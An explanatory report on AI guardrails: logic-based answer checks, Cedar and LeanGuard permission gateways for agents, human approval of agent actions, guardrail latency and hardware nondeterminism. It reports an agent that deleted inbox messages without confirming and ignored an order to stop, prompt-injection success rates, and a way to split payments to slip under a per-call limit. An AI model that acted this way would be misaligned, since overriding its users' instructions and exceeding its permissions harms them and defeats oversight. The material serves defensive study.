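The satisfiable verdict catches the kind of omission that a groundedness check misses. The reply about the funeral is true for passengers who applied in time and false for the rest, so the solver returns one scenario in which the reply is true and one in which it is false. The scenarios differ in whether the passenger applied in time, which is the condition the reply left out.

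Bayless and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional park. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, but every discount brings a $10 processing fee. Credits cost $0.60 each, come in packs of five and are worth $1 each at the gate. Visitors can pay up to half the fee with credits, but anyone who uses them gets at most 25% off. A 10% tax applies to the final expense. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that she does not have enough.

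| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season fee | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| What the visitor spends before tax | $32.50 | $23.125 in cash + $9 for credits = $32.125 |
| With 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The chatbot's answer is right if she pays in cash but wrong if she buys exactly 15 credits. Ten credits would save too little, and 20 would exceed half the fee. The solver finds both scenarios and returns "satisfiable". Bayless and colleagues had the language models Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 judge the answer, and both called it valid. Their reasoning ruled out credits because the discount would shrink, but didn't work out the total. Newer models may do better, but the solver doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right combination.

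Whether the chatbot's answer is valid depends on what "final expense" means in the policy. Amazon's rules apply the tax to what the visitor spends, including the price of the credits. If the park taxed the $38.125 fee instead, she would need $35.94 even with credits, and the chatbot's answer would be valid. The wording allows either reading, and only the park can say which it meant.

### What "up to 99%" measures

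Amazon released the checks in August 2025 and claimed "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" in AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The launch post, AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), gives the same figure but does not define verification accuracy. Byron Cook, an Amazon vice-president and co-author of the paper, repeated the 99% figure in February 2026 in All Things Distributed's *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (2026).

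The result of over 99% is for soundness, which Bayless and colleagues define as one minus the share of all checked items, approved or not, that the check wrongly approved. A buyer could easily take it to mean that the check recognises 99 out of 100 correct answers. The share of correct answers recognised, known as recall, was 15.6% at the strictest setting in their benchmark.

The benchmark contained 522 question-and-answer pairs, 349 of them with correct answers. The researchers made most of the wrong answers by altering correct ones, for instance by removing a condition or changing a yes to a no. Each example counted as three decisions, for a total of 1,566. Nobody vetted the rules beforehand. A later version of the paper on Amazon's site, also titled *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, uses 563 examples. The table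 compares the strictest setting in both versions.

| | 2025 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and approved | 163 | 169 |
| Wrong but approved (misses) | 13 | 10 |
| Correct but not approved (false alarms) | 884 | 962 |
| Wrong and not approved | 506 | 548 |
| All decisions | 1,566 | 1,689 |
| Soundness | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Precision of approvals | 92.6% | 94.4% |
| Recall | 15.6% | 14.9% |
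| Overall accuracy | 42.7% | 42.4% |

In the 2025 version, the check approved 176 answers, and 13 of those (7.4%) were wrong. The other 1,390 would have gone to revision or to a person. The differences between the versions are small, and since each example ran three times, the 13 wrong answers could come from as few as five examples.

The overall accuracy of 42.7% makes the check look worse than it is, because it counts needless refusals and wrong approvals equally. Most banks and benefits offices would consider a wrong approval worse. A check that approved everything would score 66.9% on this benchmark but let through every wrong answer.

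Soundness has the opposite fault, because a check can always improve it by approving fewer answers. A check that approves nothing scores 100%. Soundness also depends on the chatbot's accuracy, and the more accurate the chatbot is, the less useful soundness is for judging the check. If 99.5% of a chatbot's answers are correct, a check that approves every answer has a soundness of 99.5%, better than Amazon's.

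An and colleagues chose soundness over precision after feedback from customers whose chatbots handle thousands of conversations a day. Precision measures how likely an approved answer is to be correct, while soundness measures how likely any request is to receive a wrong approval. They also report recall because they acknowledge that soundness "rewards abstention". Soundness suits an operator who wants to predict the day's total of wrong approvals, but a manager deciding whether approved answers can be sent without review needs precision.

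Precision would probably be higher in practice than on the benchmark, where a third of the answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gets 980 of 1,000 answers right, and the check approves the same shares of correct and wrong answers as in the 2025 version. It would approve about 153 correct answers and, on average, half a wrong one. That makes 99.7% of its approvals correct, so there would be little reason for anyone to read the approved answers.

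About 2.3% of the remaining 847 answers, which the check did not approve, would be wrong, compared with 2% of all answers before the check. A reviewer who reads only these answers would therefore find errors at barely a higher rate than one who picks answers at random. Sorting them by verdict may help, since answers judged invalid are presumably wrong more often than those judged ambiguous, but the benchmark's scoring groups all verdicts other than "valid" together.

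### Whether the extra strictness pays

Requiring three translations to agree, instead of relying on one, made the check approve far fewer answers. In the 2025 version, misses fell from 22 to 13, but correct approvals fell from 332 to 163. The precision of approvals went from 93.8% to 92.6%, which is no real change on such small counts. In the later version, misses fell from 27 to 10 and precision rose from 92.2% to 94.4%, so the agreement test may do some good beyond reducing approvals.

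Bayless and colleagues reply that in safety-critical work, wrong approvals do far more harm than wrong rejections. How much more depends on the use. An and colleagues add that a rejection isn't a failure, because the chatbot can revise its answer or pass the customer to an agent. In the 2025 version, the stricter setting rejected about 19 additional correct answers for each wrong approval it prevented, and in the later version about nine.

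The benchmark also tested a cheaper alternative, in which three language-model judges had to agree before an answer was approved. In the 2025 version, they approved 304 correct answers and 26 wrong ones. Their precision of 92.1% was about the same as Amazon's, and they approved nearly twice as many correct answers. When the judges read Amazon's generated rules instead of the original document, they approved 259 correct answers and 18 wrong ones, a precision of 93.5%. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from restating the policy as explicit rules, even when no solver applies them.

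Judges also improve as models do. In the 2025 version, Claude Sonnet 3.7, reasoning at length, approved 678 answers, of which 80 were wrong. In the later version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 approved 671, of which 49 were wrong. Its precision was 92.7%, close to the 94.4% of Amazon's check, and it recognised 55% of correct answers, compared with 15% for Amazon's check. The two versions use slightly different sets of examples, but the gap in precision is clearly narrowing.

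Still, Amazon's check can supply a proof, which a judge can't. When the check finds an answer valid, it lists the translated facts and the rules that lead to the conclusion, and an auditor could confirm the result with a different solver. That may be very useful to a bank that has to justify an answer a year later. But the proof covers only the step from the translated facts to the conclusion, so the auditor would still have to compare the translation with what the customer wrote.

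The later version also reports results for LINC, another system that translates text into logic, which show how far abstention can raise soundness. LINC reached 99.9% soundness. Only one of the 76 answers it approved was wrong, but it recognised just 6.6% of the correct answers and produced no verdict in 696 of 1,689 attempts.

All these comparisons come from Amazon's researchers, and their altered set of questions is not public, so outsiders can't repeat the test on it. An and colleagues also acknowledge that manufactured errors may not resemble the mistakes language models really make. A chatbot might, for example, use a vague phrase that is translated into the wrong variable.

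### What people add to the rules

The benchmark's documents are short and self-contained. To test a real policy, Bayless and colleagues compared two sets of rules for the airline Ryanair's refund policy, one straight from the software and one revised by a person. They tested both on 62 items: sentences from the policy, and questions and answers written by a language model and by three people.

The unrevised rules missed exceptions. Early in the policy, passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund. A later part lists exceptions, such as passengers whom the airline refused to board. The software turned both parts into absolute rules. When a test answer correctly promised a refund to a passenger who was refused boarding, the verdict was "impossible", because one rule granted the refund and the other denied it. The verdict came with the two conflicting rules, which made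 the error in the rules easy to find.

Other problems were in the policy itself. It covered a death before the day of travel, but it was unclear whether it covered a death on the day. It also offered a possible refund after a delay of five hours, but it was unclear whether passengers who flew anyway could claim it. A language model can choose an interpretation, but only the airline has the authority to decide which one applies. Cook says one of the main challenges for automated reasoning is that groups of people find it hard to agree on what their own rules mean.

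Revising the rules took several person-hours. Afterwards the check approved 20 of the 44 correct items instead of 11, which raised recall from 25.0% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. These results are encouraging, but they cover only one policy, and the person who revised the rules ran some of the tests during the revision. Only about a third of the items were held out. The absence of wrong approvals is also weak evidence, because a check whose approvals were wrong one time in ten would still make 20 correct approvals in a row about 12% of the time.

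Even after revision, more than half of the correct items did not pass the check. For the airline, vetting reduces the number of answers that must be handled another way, but many remain.

Vetting also shifts human oversight from individual answers to the rules. An expert reads each rule once, and that work applies to every later conversation. But if the expert mistakenly approves a rule that allows applications up to 90 days after the flight, the check will prove the same wrong answer for every customer who asks. When the airline changes its policy, a guardrail that uses a numbered version of the rules keeps using that version until someone deploys a new one.

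Experts may not be able to vet large documents properly. The researchers ran the software on a 274-page document and got 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. At two minutes a rule, reading them all once would take about 49 hours, and a reader who checks the rules one by one can easily miss how they interact.

### Rewriting until the proof succeeds

If an answer fails the check, the deployer's software can ask the language model for a new draft instead of sending the answer straight to a person. The request includes the verdict and the conflicting rules or missing condition. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends a limit of two to five rounds. After that, the software can block the answer or send the best draft with a warning.

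Bayless and colleagues tried this on customer policies from six businesses. After three rounds, the share of valid answers rose from 10.8% to 43.9%, and in the later version from 9% to 46%. An and colleagues report that within five rounds, 83% of the invalid answers and 69% of the satisfiable ones became valid, but only 25% of the ambiguous ones and none of the impossible ones did. Rewording doesn't help much when the rules lack a variable or contradict each other.

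These figures count answers that the check approved, which may not all be correct. The researchers also ran the loop for up to ten rounds on the benchmark, and the number of valid answers rose from 55 to 123 out of 522. The panel of three judges then assessed the results, and the paper's figures imply that it rejected about 53 of the 123. Since the panel also rejects most correct answers, many of those 53 may be correct. The loop did better than the other methods on the 14 questions that the documents could not answer. It ended with an approved answer to one of them, while the panel's own loop approved nine.

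A draft can also pass because it makes a weaker claim. "You can have the discount if you applied before you flew" is valid for every passenger, including those who didn't apply before flying. This reply is better than the original because it tells the woman the condition, but she still has to work out whether she meets it.

Bayless and colleagues report that each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, mainly because of the three translations, and the later version repeats the figure. Three rewrites require four checks, which take 20 to 60 seconds at that rate, plus the time to write the new drafts. AWS nevertheless tells start-ups that the rewriting "happens in milliseconds". AWS also charges for every check whatever the verdict, so each round adds to the cost.

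### What the check does not cover

A verdict of "valid" applies only to the parts of the text that the policy's variables can express. AWS gives the example of a student who writes that he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the check may return "valid". It should list the word "fake" among the parts it could not translate, but the deployer's software has to read that list.

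The check also takes the facts of the case as given. If the woman wrongly tells the chatbot that she applied before her flight, an answer promising her the discount passes the check. The airline can discover the mistake only by looking at its booking records.

The check can't assess an answer if nothing in it fits the policy's variables. AWS suggests serving such answers without this check or leaving them to other guardrails. The benchmark counts them as not approved, so a deployer who serves them may let through errors that the benchmark counts as stopped. When only part of an answer fits, AWS's sample code bases the overall verdict on that part alone, so a reply with one proven claim and one unchecked claim comes out as valid.

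The check can also be skipped without anyone noticing. On two of Amazon's interfaces, developers have to mark the text to be checked. If they forget, the reply goes out unchecked and no error appears. The only sign is a usage counter that reads zero.

The check only reports what it finds. It cannot start until the chatbot has finished writing its reply, so the customer has to wait for both. It supports only US English. Source documents are limited to 50,000 characters, so deployers must split longer ones and merge the resulting rules. Policies with many variables slow the check down, and exponents or irrational numbers may stop it from reaching a verdict.

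Amazon promotes the checks with its own claims of savings, not independent measurements. According to AWS News Feed's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* (2026), a customer called FETG cut the effort of setting up rules by 80% and its compliance overhead by 50%. Engineers in Amazon's own delivery business used to spend about eight hours comparing each plan for electric-vehicle chargers with regulations and technical standards. AWS claims that the new system does this in minutes, with "no probabilistic uncertainty".

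That last claim goes too far, because a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the plans and extracts values such as cable sizes before the solver tests them. If it extracts the wrong size, the solver may prove that this size meets the standard even though the plan specifies a different one. The engineers still make the final decision, but they have to compare the extracted values with the plan to catch such an error, which is part of the work the system is meant to save them.

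## Limits on what AI agents may do

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling other software, for instance to look up a booking, change a record or send a payment. If an airline's chatbot can pay refunds itself, a check on its replies comes too late, because the agent may already have sent the money when it writes to the customer. A reply such as "Your refund is on its way" will also pass most filters, even if the agent sent the money to someone else's account.

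The check therefore has to run after the model proposes a call and before the other software carries it out. An instruction in the prompt cannot replace this check. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

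### One refund, from request to payment

Suppose the airline lets its agent pay refunds of up to $200 and wants a clerk to approve anything larger.

The agent first needs an identity of its own. An agent that logs in with a clerk's account can do anything she can, which probably includes cancelling bookings and looking up passport numbers, and its mistakes would appear in the log under her name. In December 2026, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which gives every agent and sub-agent a separate, verifiable identity, according to ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026). KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) describes the service as still in preview.

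The agent then sends its call to a gateway, which compares the call with the airline's rules before passing it to the payment system. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes such a gateway. The gateway can check only the calls that go through it, so the airline should make sure the agent has no other route to the payment system, such as a password of its own.

If a refund is above $200, a clerk decides whether the AI agent may send it. She needs to see the amount, the account and the reason, and her approval should cover only that payment. Otherwise the agent could get approval for $350 and then send $3,500.

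Someone also has to be able to stop the agent. Felipe Fernandez of the security vendor Fortinet Federal calls this a "kill switch" in a report by MeriTalk (2026), and recommends putting such controls outside the agent and its model. The case of the researcher's inbox shows why. The airline could disable the agent's identity or close the gateway, and both would work regardless of what the model does. But stopping the agent doesn't reverse payments already sent, so staff also need a log that records every call, the rule that decided it and the person who approved it.

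### Writing the rule

Amazon's gateway uses rules in Cedar, an open-source language for permissions. The airline's limit might look like this, with invented names and a shortened gateway address:

```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___pay_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"airline-gateway"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
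  context.input.amount <= 200
};
```

The first three lines inside the brackets specify who may act, what they may do and through which gateway. The conditions after "when" limit this to the refund agent and to amounts of at most $200. If the airline added a second rule, starting with "forbid", that matched any refund to a gift card, the gateway would refuse those refunds even when the first rule permits them. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, a single matching "forbid" is enough to refuse a call. If no "forbid" matches, the gateway allows the call only if at least one "permit" does.

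| Requested refund | Matching rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $200 to the original card | permit | Allow |
| $350 to the original card | none | Deny |
| $150 to a gift card | permit and forbid | Deny |

These rules have no third result for "ask a clerk", so the airline has to build that step itself, for example by giving the agent a second tool that puts a request in the clerk's queue. The clerk can then pay the $350 using her own permissions.

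It is easy to make small mistakes in such a rule. AWS's guide describes a refund limit of "$500 or less", but its code requires an amount below $500, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500. AWS can also generate Cedar from a plain English sentence, and tells deployers to verify the result. AWS's *Prove It, Part 2* describes an automated check, run before a rule takes effect, for rules that allow everything, deny everything or have no effect. The check would not catch a limit of $2,000 where the airline meant $200. Deployers can find such errors by trying calls that should fail, as AWS does in a sample test with a $750 refund.

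AWS claims that the rules hold however anyone prompts the agent, which is fair for the amount in a single call. But Cedar evaluates each request separately, so an attacker who got the agent to pay 50 refunds of $200 would receive $10,000 without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the airline's software would have to supply a running total.

The limit also does not check whether the airline owes the refund. The airline could add a condition that the customer applied before the flight, but the value for that condition has to come from the booking system, because the model could fill in the wrong one.

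### What LeanGuard proves about a call

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. None included a proof that its software enforces those permissions correctly. In November, *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) presented LeanGuard, which partly addresses this gap. Its rules are written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

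LeanGuard decides on each call in much the same way as Cedar, but adds requirements and a test for errors:

allow = at least one permit holds AND every requirement holds AND no forbid holds AND no rule produces an error

Because of the test for errors, LeanGuard refuses a call when data is missing. Rules can also refer to earlier events, so the airline could require the agent to look up the booking first and to pay each refund only once. Software called an adapter gets the facts from the company's database, so the model can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer agreed. Each approval covers one exact call and works once. LeanGuard also records each call before sending it, and if the result never comes back, it does not let the agent simply repeat a single-use payment.

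The researchers proved that every call LeanGuard allows satisfies the formal rules. The proof covers every possible history of events, so nobody has to write a new proof for each call.

This guarantee assumes that the adapter reports the database correctly and that every call that matters goes through LeanGuard. Like Amazon's proofs about answers, it also depends on the rules being right. An AI tool drafted them from written policies, and the researchers corrected them by hand. The proof also doesn't cover turning a customer's "yes, go ahead" into a recorded approval. A language model did this in the experiments and sometimes got the approval wrong.

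Sankar and colleagues tested five small and medium-sized Qwen models on 278 simulated customer-service tasks with and without LeanGuard, for 1,390 runs per setting. Without LeanGuard, the agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls in 28 runs. With it, they carried out none, which follows from the design because the researchers used LeanGuard's own rules to count violations.

LeanGuard may reduce how much legitimate work agents complete. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without it and 70.9% with it when each refusal named the broken rule and gave a hint. That is about 25 fewer tasks, though the difference may be due to chance. When LeanGuard refused calls without explanation, completion fell to 68.9%, and the agents repeated the same forbidden call more often. Losing roughly one completed task for each run with a forbidden call seems reasonable if a clerk can finish the task later,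 because a wrong payment is harder to fix than an unfinished task.

In a second benchmark, attackers tried to hijack the agents. Attacks in the user's own message succeeded 57.9% of the time without LeanGuard and 5.9% with it. For attacks hidden in material the agent reads, the success rate fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the researchers had given the agents no permission to change anything, and the share of legitimate tasks they completed dropped from 53.1% to 12.5%. In travel, finance and legal work it dropped to zero. The agents did as well as before only in telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely needed changes. The test therefore does not measure how well LeanGuard would separate honest refunds from fraudulent ones at an airline whose agent is allowed to pay them.

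LeanGuard also can't stop harm in the text of a reply. In the 289 attacks that still succeeded, it allowed no call that changed anything. The damage was in what the agents wrote, such as medical advice that ignored an allergy or a false reason for asking for card details. An agent with strict permissions still needs the filters and document checks that a chatbot needs.

More capable models did not always resist attacks better. Among the four smaller models, the success rate of direct attacks rose with size from 46.7% to 74.4%, but it was 40.3% for the largest model. Current commercial models may be much safer, but they vary. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test the company commissioned, in which attacks hidden in outside material succeeded 0.09% of the time against its own latest models with permission checks off, and 19% of the time against OpenAI's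 GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Two officials disagree

Two US officials took opposite positions on human review at a conference in Washington on October 21, 2026. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that one of them, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer has the staff or contractors for it. He wants agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring of networks and tools. He would let them run without a person only in an agency that has a good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and keeps a protected buffer zone between those networks and the outside.

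Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human always has to be in the loop. He compared deploying AI to giving a gun to a child, where the adult remains responsible for the consequences.

Rojas has a point about the workload. If an agency's agents take 10,000 actions a day and each review takes a minute, the reviews fill the working day of about 21 people. If a rule requires them anyway, staff will probably approve actions without thinking about them. But agents can still make wrong decisions when there are too few staff to review them. Minimal privileges limit how much damage an agent can do, and network monitoring may reveal that it is reading files it doesn't need. Neither would catch an agent that stays within its permissions but wrongly rejects a farmer's application.

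Phogat is right that the agency stays responsible, and a person may notice something the rules don't cover. But his gun comparison supports Rojas's minimal privileges at least as well, since the safest thing to do with a gun is to lock it away. An agency can also be responsible for an agent's actions without approving each one in advance.

Rojas and Phogat may disagree less than they seem to. According to MeriTalk, Rojas doubted that agencies can keep a person involved at every step, and neither account of the event reports Phogat demanding that. An agency could require approval only for payments above a limit or actions it can't reverse. If those were 5% of the 10,000 actions, one person could just manage to review all 500.

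Marc Brooker, an AWS vice-president, prefers people "on the loop", according to Mint's *Amazon offers trustworthy AI agents with humans in charge*. He means that managers define in advance what agents may do. The US bank examiners use the term more strictly.

### How people answer an agent's requests

Phogat's position depends on whether people examine what they approve. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

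The testers were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the testers refused only one in seven, so approval would be a weak safeguard even after a large correction.

Yan's experiment suggests that fatigue is not the whole explanation. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This group got an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but blocked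 only 40% of the unrequested actions. They had explicitly approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, nearly everyone allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. The groups were also small, and Yan did not assign everyone to them at random. But the result gives deployers reason to doubt that people will read requests more carefully just because they get fewer of them.

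People can't judge a request they don't understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them; 80 involved automatic approval, and 31 involved a request that didn't make clear what the command would do. For instance, a request to run a script may look routine even though the script deletes files. Software practitioners had similar trouble in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). After one refused several requests, the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. The study suggests that requests should show whether the user can undo the action, with stronger warnings where that is difficult.

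People seem to engage more when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and 3% of its requests for individual actions, although many of those rejections may reflect users' preferences rather than concerns about safety. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A person may add little, however, when a good automatic check has already run. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers had refused only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. The testers might have done better if they had reviewed only a few doubtful commands, but Anthropic did not test that.

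## Hardware and hosting

An automatic check that replaces human approval has to finish while the customer waits, and its speed depends on the chips it runs on. The location of those chips determines which checks the deployer can use, who can read the text being checked, and whether an auditor can later reproduce the result.

### A time budget for one reply

Suppose the airline wants its chatbot to finish each reply within five seconds. Finding the right policy pages takes 0.2 seconds and writing the draft takes 3 seconds, which leaves 1.8 seconds for checks.

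*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) gives times of about 0.04 seconds for a small classifier and roughly 0.2 to 0.6 seconds for large guard models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Amazon reports that its Automated Reasoning checks take 5 to 15 seconds. The table combines these figures with the invented times for retrieval and writing.

| Step | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifier checks the message | 0.04 s | 0.04 s |
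| Software finds the policy pages | 0.2 s | 0.24 s |
| Model writes the draft | 3 s | 3.24 s |
| Large guard model checks the draft | 0.2–0.6 s | 3.4–3.8 s |
| Automated Reasoning checks test the draft | 5–15 s | 8.4–18.8 s |

The classifier and the guard model fit within the time budget, but the logical check exceeds it even at its fastest. Running it at the same time as the guard model would save at most 0.6 seconds. The airline could still use the logical check for emails, or for refund decisions that a clerk will look at the next day, because nobody is waiting for an immediate reply.

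Many chatbots display their words as the model writes them, so the customer starts reading after perhaps half a second. If a check needs the whole draft, the customer sees nothing for more than three seconds, even when the check itself is quick. Checks on the customer's message add less delay because they can run while the model writes. In *SoK*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested nine guardrails on NVIDIA's H800 data-centre chips. One of them, SelfDefend, works this way and added almost no delay. When checks run in parallel, the deployer pays for some drafts that it throws away, and an agent must not act on a request until the check has finished.

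Most of the guardrails in that test added no more than about half a second of delay. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before each verdict, was much slower and used the most memory. But when used to check inputs, it missed 28% of attacks on average, compared with about 60% for Prompt Guard, a tiny model with negligible delay.

Memory matters most to deployers who run their own machines. At two bytes per parameter, a guard model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 GB just to load, and it may have to share a chip with the chatbot. A model with 322 million parameters needs about 0.6 GB.

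### COGNIT-Guard and the 50-millisecond target

Chen designed COGNIT-Guard, a filter for incoming messages, to take less than 50 milliseconds. An ordinary processor (CPU) first runs a simple classifier based on word frequencies. If the classifier is at least 70% confident, the filter uses its result. Otherwise the message goes to a model with 322 million parameters on a neural processor (NPU), a chip built for the arithmetic such models need. Chen used Huawei's Ascend 910C as the NPU.

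In a live test with 130 messages, the CPU settled 123 and passed on 7 (5.38%). The average time was

38.91 ms + 0.0538 × (28.80 ms + 21.77 ms) = 41.63 ms

where 38.91 ms is the CPU's time, 28.80 ms is the handover to the NPU, and 21.77 ms is the NPU's own work. The filter therefore meets its target on average. But the messages it passed on took about 89 ms each, and the slowest 5% of all messages took more than 76 ms, so it misses the target on the doubtful cases.

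By the same figures, sending every message straight to the NPU would take about 51 ms. The split saves 9 ms per message on average but makes a doubtful message 39 ms slower. Neither difference would be noticeable in the airline's chat. The split is more useful to a service with heavy traffic, because it keeps about 95% of messages off the more specialised chip.

The need for speed also limits what the filter can give a human reviewer. The CPU classifier can look up similar training examples as evidence for its verdict, but doing so raises its average time from 39 to 85 ms, so the live version leaves the lookup out. A deployer could run it afterwards, only for messages that a person will review.

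Chen's main test used Chinese legal and compliance questions, 238 legitimate and 369 that broke the rules. Before any training on such questions, the NPU model wrongly flagged 85 of the 238 legitimate ones (35.7%). One legitimate question was whether posting radical slogans on foreign platforms is a crime under a particular article of the criminal law. A government portal would get many questions like this from people who want to obey the law, and a filter that reacts to the frightening words would turn them away.

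For the NPU model alone, training on similar examples reduced false alarms to 1 in 238 and misses from 57 to 6. The combined system raised no false alarms in the live test, but only 48 of the test messages were harmless. When Chen simulated the same 70% threshold on a larger set, the false-alarm rate was 2.5%.

The improvement did not carry over to other subjects. On 2,100 general safety questions, the best version of the NPU model raised false alarms on 19.8% of the safe ones and was right 65.0% of the time. A filter that passed everything would have been right 67.0% of the time, because 1,406 of the questions were safe. Chen's figures also imply that the model missed about two thirds of the unsafe questions. These were converted from multiple-choice questions, so they may not closely resemble real messages, but deployers should not expect such a filter to work on their own traffic without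 training it on examples of that traffic.

### Why the same model can answer differently

A language model makes its choices by multiplying and adding billions of numbers, and a computer can store each number only to a limited precision. The common 16-bit format bf16 keeps about two to three significant digits. Between 256 and 512 it can store only even whole numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result:

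(256 + 1) + 1 = 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) = 258

In the first sum, each 1 is so small that rounding removes it. Chips usually add in a finer format and round at the end, so real differences are much smaller than this, but not zero. NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips divide long sums into different pieces, and two generations of the same chip can also differ in this way.

Batching has a similar effect. A server processes several customers' requests together to use a chip efficiently, and the number of requests can change how the chip divides up its sums. The woman's answer may therefore depend slightly on how many other people were writing to the chatbot at the time.

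Most of these differences don't change the output, because the model's most probable next word is well ahead of the others. When two words are almost tied, a tiny difference can decide which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply follows from that word, so choosing "You can" over "You cannot" may lead to a very different letter.

Filters are similarly sensitive near their threshold. The guard model in the earlier example gave a probability of 0.310, just above the threshold of 0.3. If the gap between the two raw scores grew from 0.80 to 0.85, the probability would drop to 0.299 and the filter would pass the message. The order of addition rarely changes a score that much, but a smaller change could alter the result for a message even closer to the threshold.

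A deployer can compress a model by storing each parameter in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. At 4 bits, a model with 70 billion parameters shrinks from about 140 GB to 35 GB. Because this changes the parameters, the compressed model may differ from the original in the same way every time it runs. Its average accuracy can look unchanged if new errors and new correct answers cancel out, so the deployer should compare the two versions case by case. The deployer should also count refusals separately from wrong answers, since compression could make a model less likely to refuse requests it should refuse without making its answers less accurate.

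### Three faults across Anthropic's hardware

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Trainium chips, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company missed this goal in August and early September 2025.

In the most widespread fault, Anthropic's software sent some short requests to servers configured for very long ones, which made the answers to those requests worse. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change in how the company distributed its traffic then raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. The share varied widely with where customers bought the model, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Some customers were affected more than these averages suggest, because after one request went to the wrong server,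 the rest of the conversation was likely to go there too.

A wrong setting on Anthropic's TPU servers caused the second fault, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The fault did not affect customers on Amazon's or Google's platforms.

The remaining fault came from number formats. Some TPU calculations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones, so different parts of the system could rank different words as the most probable, and the most probable word sometimes dropped out. Anthropic had been working around this since December 2024. In August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper error in a shortcut for finding the most probable words. The shortcut sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time, and switching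 on debugging tools could change the outcome. The code gave correct results on CPUs. Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic reports how many requests the routing fault affected, but not how much worse the answers were. Its regular evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Faults in the underlying system may therefore be harder to detect when the model is better. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations, so the company relied on user complaints.

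Deployers would also have had trouble finding such a fault. If the fault affects 0.8% of replies, a random sample of 100 contains no affected replies about 45% of the time. Deployers would do better to send the same test questions every day and compare the answers with earlier ones, since a sudden change points to the provider's system rather than to what customers are asking.

### What an auditor can reproduce

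A year after the chatbot refused the woman a refund, an auditor might send it the same message and get an approval. This doesn't show that the log is false or that anyone tampered with the system, because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random. The auditor may be able to turn this randomness off by setting a parameter called the temperature to zero, but the answer could still differ if the provider has changed the chips, the batch size, the number format or the model itself.

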